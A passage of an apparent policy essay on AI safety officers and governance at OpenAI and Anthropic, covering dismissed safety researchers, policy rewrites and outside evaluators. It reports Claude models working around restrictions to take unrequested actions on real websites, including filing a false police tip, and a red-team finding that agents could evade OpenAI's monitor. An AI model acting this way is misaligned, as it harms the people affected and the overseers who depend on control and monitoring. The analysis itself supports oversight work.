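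Jackson thinks no private company should make this decision, since competitors may exploit any delay. An officer who persuades a sympathetic chief executive to delay once may fail the next time a competitor is a month ahead.

### Three dismissals in October

During the same week, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on written arguments that models are safe. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate the break-in independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. METR published a detailed report in late August.

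The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October. OpenAI then said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October, it called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

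Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Each describes different events.

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.
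- **Wang** says that the reason given to her was access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had granted the access for recruiting, she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping models "monitorable", which means that people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch bad intentions in it. The letter says that he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

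They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's newest models becoming harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their own work.

If Korbak's account is accurate, contact with METR is therefore central to his dismissal, but it has no evident connection with Wang's. OpenAI has not linked any of the three to METR. A company investigating a break-in by its own software has good reason to control what information gets out, since the details could help other attackers, and it may hold evidence that it cannot publish without harming the people involved. Korbak may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI would have overlooked it if his discussions with METR had been more welcome. Neither side has released enough information to settle this.

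The researchers worry more about the effect on their colleagues still at OpenAI. They write that the company had encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that employees can no longer tell which conduct might get them fired. They ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This is the researchers' assessment of other people's fears, and nobody has measured whether staff now raise fewer objections. But if staff believe that colleagues lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator, and nobody will explain what the rule was, they have reason to talk less, even if OpenAI acted in good faith.

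Protecting the person in charge of safety would not have helped any of the three, because none of them was the designated officer. Korbak says he learned of the decision in a meeting with the company's head of safety. Rule 38a-1 has the same limit, because it lets the board protect a fund's CCO but not the CCO's staff. California's SB 53 might not have helped Korbak either, because it protects reports to managers and certain officials, and outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients.

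The letter is addressed to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The committee can halt a model's release, but to hear the dismissed staff's views on their dismissals, it would have had to ask before OpenAI took their badges.

### Anthropic's lapses and its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has published details of its own policy breaches but almost nothing about disagreements over them. The lapses it disclosed in October 2024 included finishing one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve the tests. It also admitted replacing the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

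The company responded to three of the four lapses it listed by changing or clarifying the policy. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, clarified the wording on replacing tests, and noted that its methods could not yet establish the promised safety margin. It described a change in practice only for the fourth lapse, the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that change was to track such gaps systematically. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. The responsible scaling officer (RSO) was responsible for implementing the policy during that year, but the company has not said whether the RSO found the lapses, approved the late tests or objected to them.

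In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to explain the risk that a model was pursuing goals of its own if that model could automate AI research. On 10 February, the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

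Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy and removed the company's commitment to stop on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a long list of complaints about Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with regulation contained no binding rules on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and a reply by Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

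Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that Anthropic had made many costly choices for safety in the same year. He accepted that some items on Calvin's list were mistakes. The argument about staying at the frontier has some force, since a developer that falls far behind will have less influence over others. But it applies whenever staying at the frontier conflicts with keeping a promise, so a safety officer who accepts it in general will find it hard to resist in a particular case.

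More is known about the RSO's part in this rewrite than in most of these events. Anthropic's policy says that the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, so if the company followed it, the RSO supported loosening the rule. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had named RSO in October 2024, defended the rewrite in an interview with Time magazine, arguing that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. He may well have been persuaded on the merits, but outsiders can't tell whether an RSO with no shares and a more secure post would also have agreed with the chief executive.

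After readers asked for clarification, the company stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. An RSO gains little from this, because an officer can only recommend a pause, not hold executives to it, unless the policy requires one.

### Mythos and the false police tip

Anthropic has delayed the general release of its Mythos models, its most capable, and Amodei lists this among the decisions that cost the company money. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several of the cases Amodei lists, other legitimate considerations forced the decision, some of them not obvious to the public. A shortage of computing power, for example, can make a company restrict a model whatever its safety staff think. Under the scaling policy, the RSO and the chief executive jointly approve such decisions. Anthropic has not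 said who first proposed the delay or whether anyone opposed it.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 9 October 2026, when it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken actions nobody had asked for on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

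Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably slowed some of its research. It did so after the incidents, though, and has not explained what the RSO knew about these evaluations beforehand. The company has also struggled to describe such events neutrally. One of Calvin's complaints concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed hacking by Claude on a faulty set-up and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. An RSO with the right to address the board alone could give directors a second opinion on how serious such an incident was.

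The most widely read objection from inside Anthropic came from someone with no safety post. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked on the early stages of training models resigned and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the resignation letter drew more than 100 million views and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back the same bill. A designated officer could also threaten to resign publicly, and executives might take the threat seriously. But the officer can resign only once, and the company is then free to appoint someone more agreeable.

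### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026 both companies began giving outside evaluators ongoing access to their internal work. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

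Altman had promised on 12 September to give evaluators similar access at OpenAI. The three researchers OpenAI fired feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

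| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent |
| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; may request delays |

These evaluators have some of the independence that internal officers lack. The chief executive does not set their pay or decide their promotion, and they can tell the public what they found. In an encouraging early case, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR reported that an agent could evade the system in several ways. It also reported that when the tests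 began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. It may have planned to do so already, but the public can rarely see so clearly what followed an internal objection. METR has also publicly questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

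METR's access to AI companies is a weaker check than bank examination. A bank examiner represents a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI granted the access voluntarily and can presumably end it or decline to renew it, which gives an evaluator the same reason for tact as an employee who wants to keep a job. Delay also matters more for an AI model than for a bank's accounts, because a warning published a month after release may come too late to prevent harm.

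Evaluators also depend on insiders, because an evaluator with access to millions of documents needs someone to explain which ones matter. At OpenAI, that person was Korbak. Compliance officers who work only for a fund rely on insiders in the same way. If employees think it is dangerous to speak openly with METR, its access will be less useful, however much its contract allows it to see.

The field is also small. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise, but they mean an evaluator may be assessing a future employer or former colleagues. Tirole's worry that an agent can reward its supervisor with something other than money also applies here.

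Outside evaluators can provide some of the independence of an internal officer, but not the officer's authority. Neither company has announced that evaluators can stop a release.

### No public case of an officer overruling a chief executive

The table grades the main events by the best evidence for them.

| Event | Best evidence | Part played by a designated officer | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
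| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Company statements; reasons disputed | None known | Yes, then reversed within five days |
| GPT-4 tested in India without approval | Named former employee; Microsoft confirmed it | Companies bypassed a joint safety board | No |
| Short testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous staff; company denies cutting corners | Preparedness team ran the tests | No |
| OpenAI safety executive fired, January 2026 | Press report; both sides dispute the reason | Opposed a planned feature | No change reported at the time |
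| OpenAI slows a model, August 2026 | Company statement | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Company statement | Head of safety explained the decision | Yes |
| OpenAI fires three safety staff | Company and named people; reasons disputed | Head of safety told Korbak | No |
| Anthropic's lapses, 2024 | Company statement | Unknown | Company amended its policy |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, 2026 | Company statement | RSO defended it | Company loosened a rule |
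| Mythos delayed | Chief executive's statement | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude's unintended actions | Company statement | Unknown | Company suspended internet access in tests |

No AI safety officer is publicly known to have overruled a chief executive. When a company has held back a model, its chief executive has either supported caution or given no sign of opposing it. The only people known to have overruled a chief executive are OpenAI's directors, who did so in 2023.

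Safety officers may have won disagreements that never became public. Companies choose which decisions to disclose, and a chief executive who gave way to an RSO would have little reason to advertise it. Contracts, legal privilege and concern for trade secrets also keep outsiders from seeing draft risk assessments and the accompanying emails. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned under their exit agreements if they criticised the company, so some of the people who knew most about its early disputes had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Officers who stay in their posts have even more reason to be discreet, because executives will stop confiding in them if they discuss these disagreements in public.

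A veto can also work without being used, by discouraging bad proposals, as in Landier and colleagues' model. An AI developer might therefore have few open disputes either because its officer is effective or because the officer has stopped objecting. If an RSO privately persuaded the chief executive to spend another month on tests, the public would see only a later release date.
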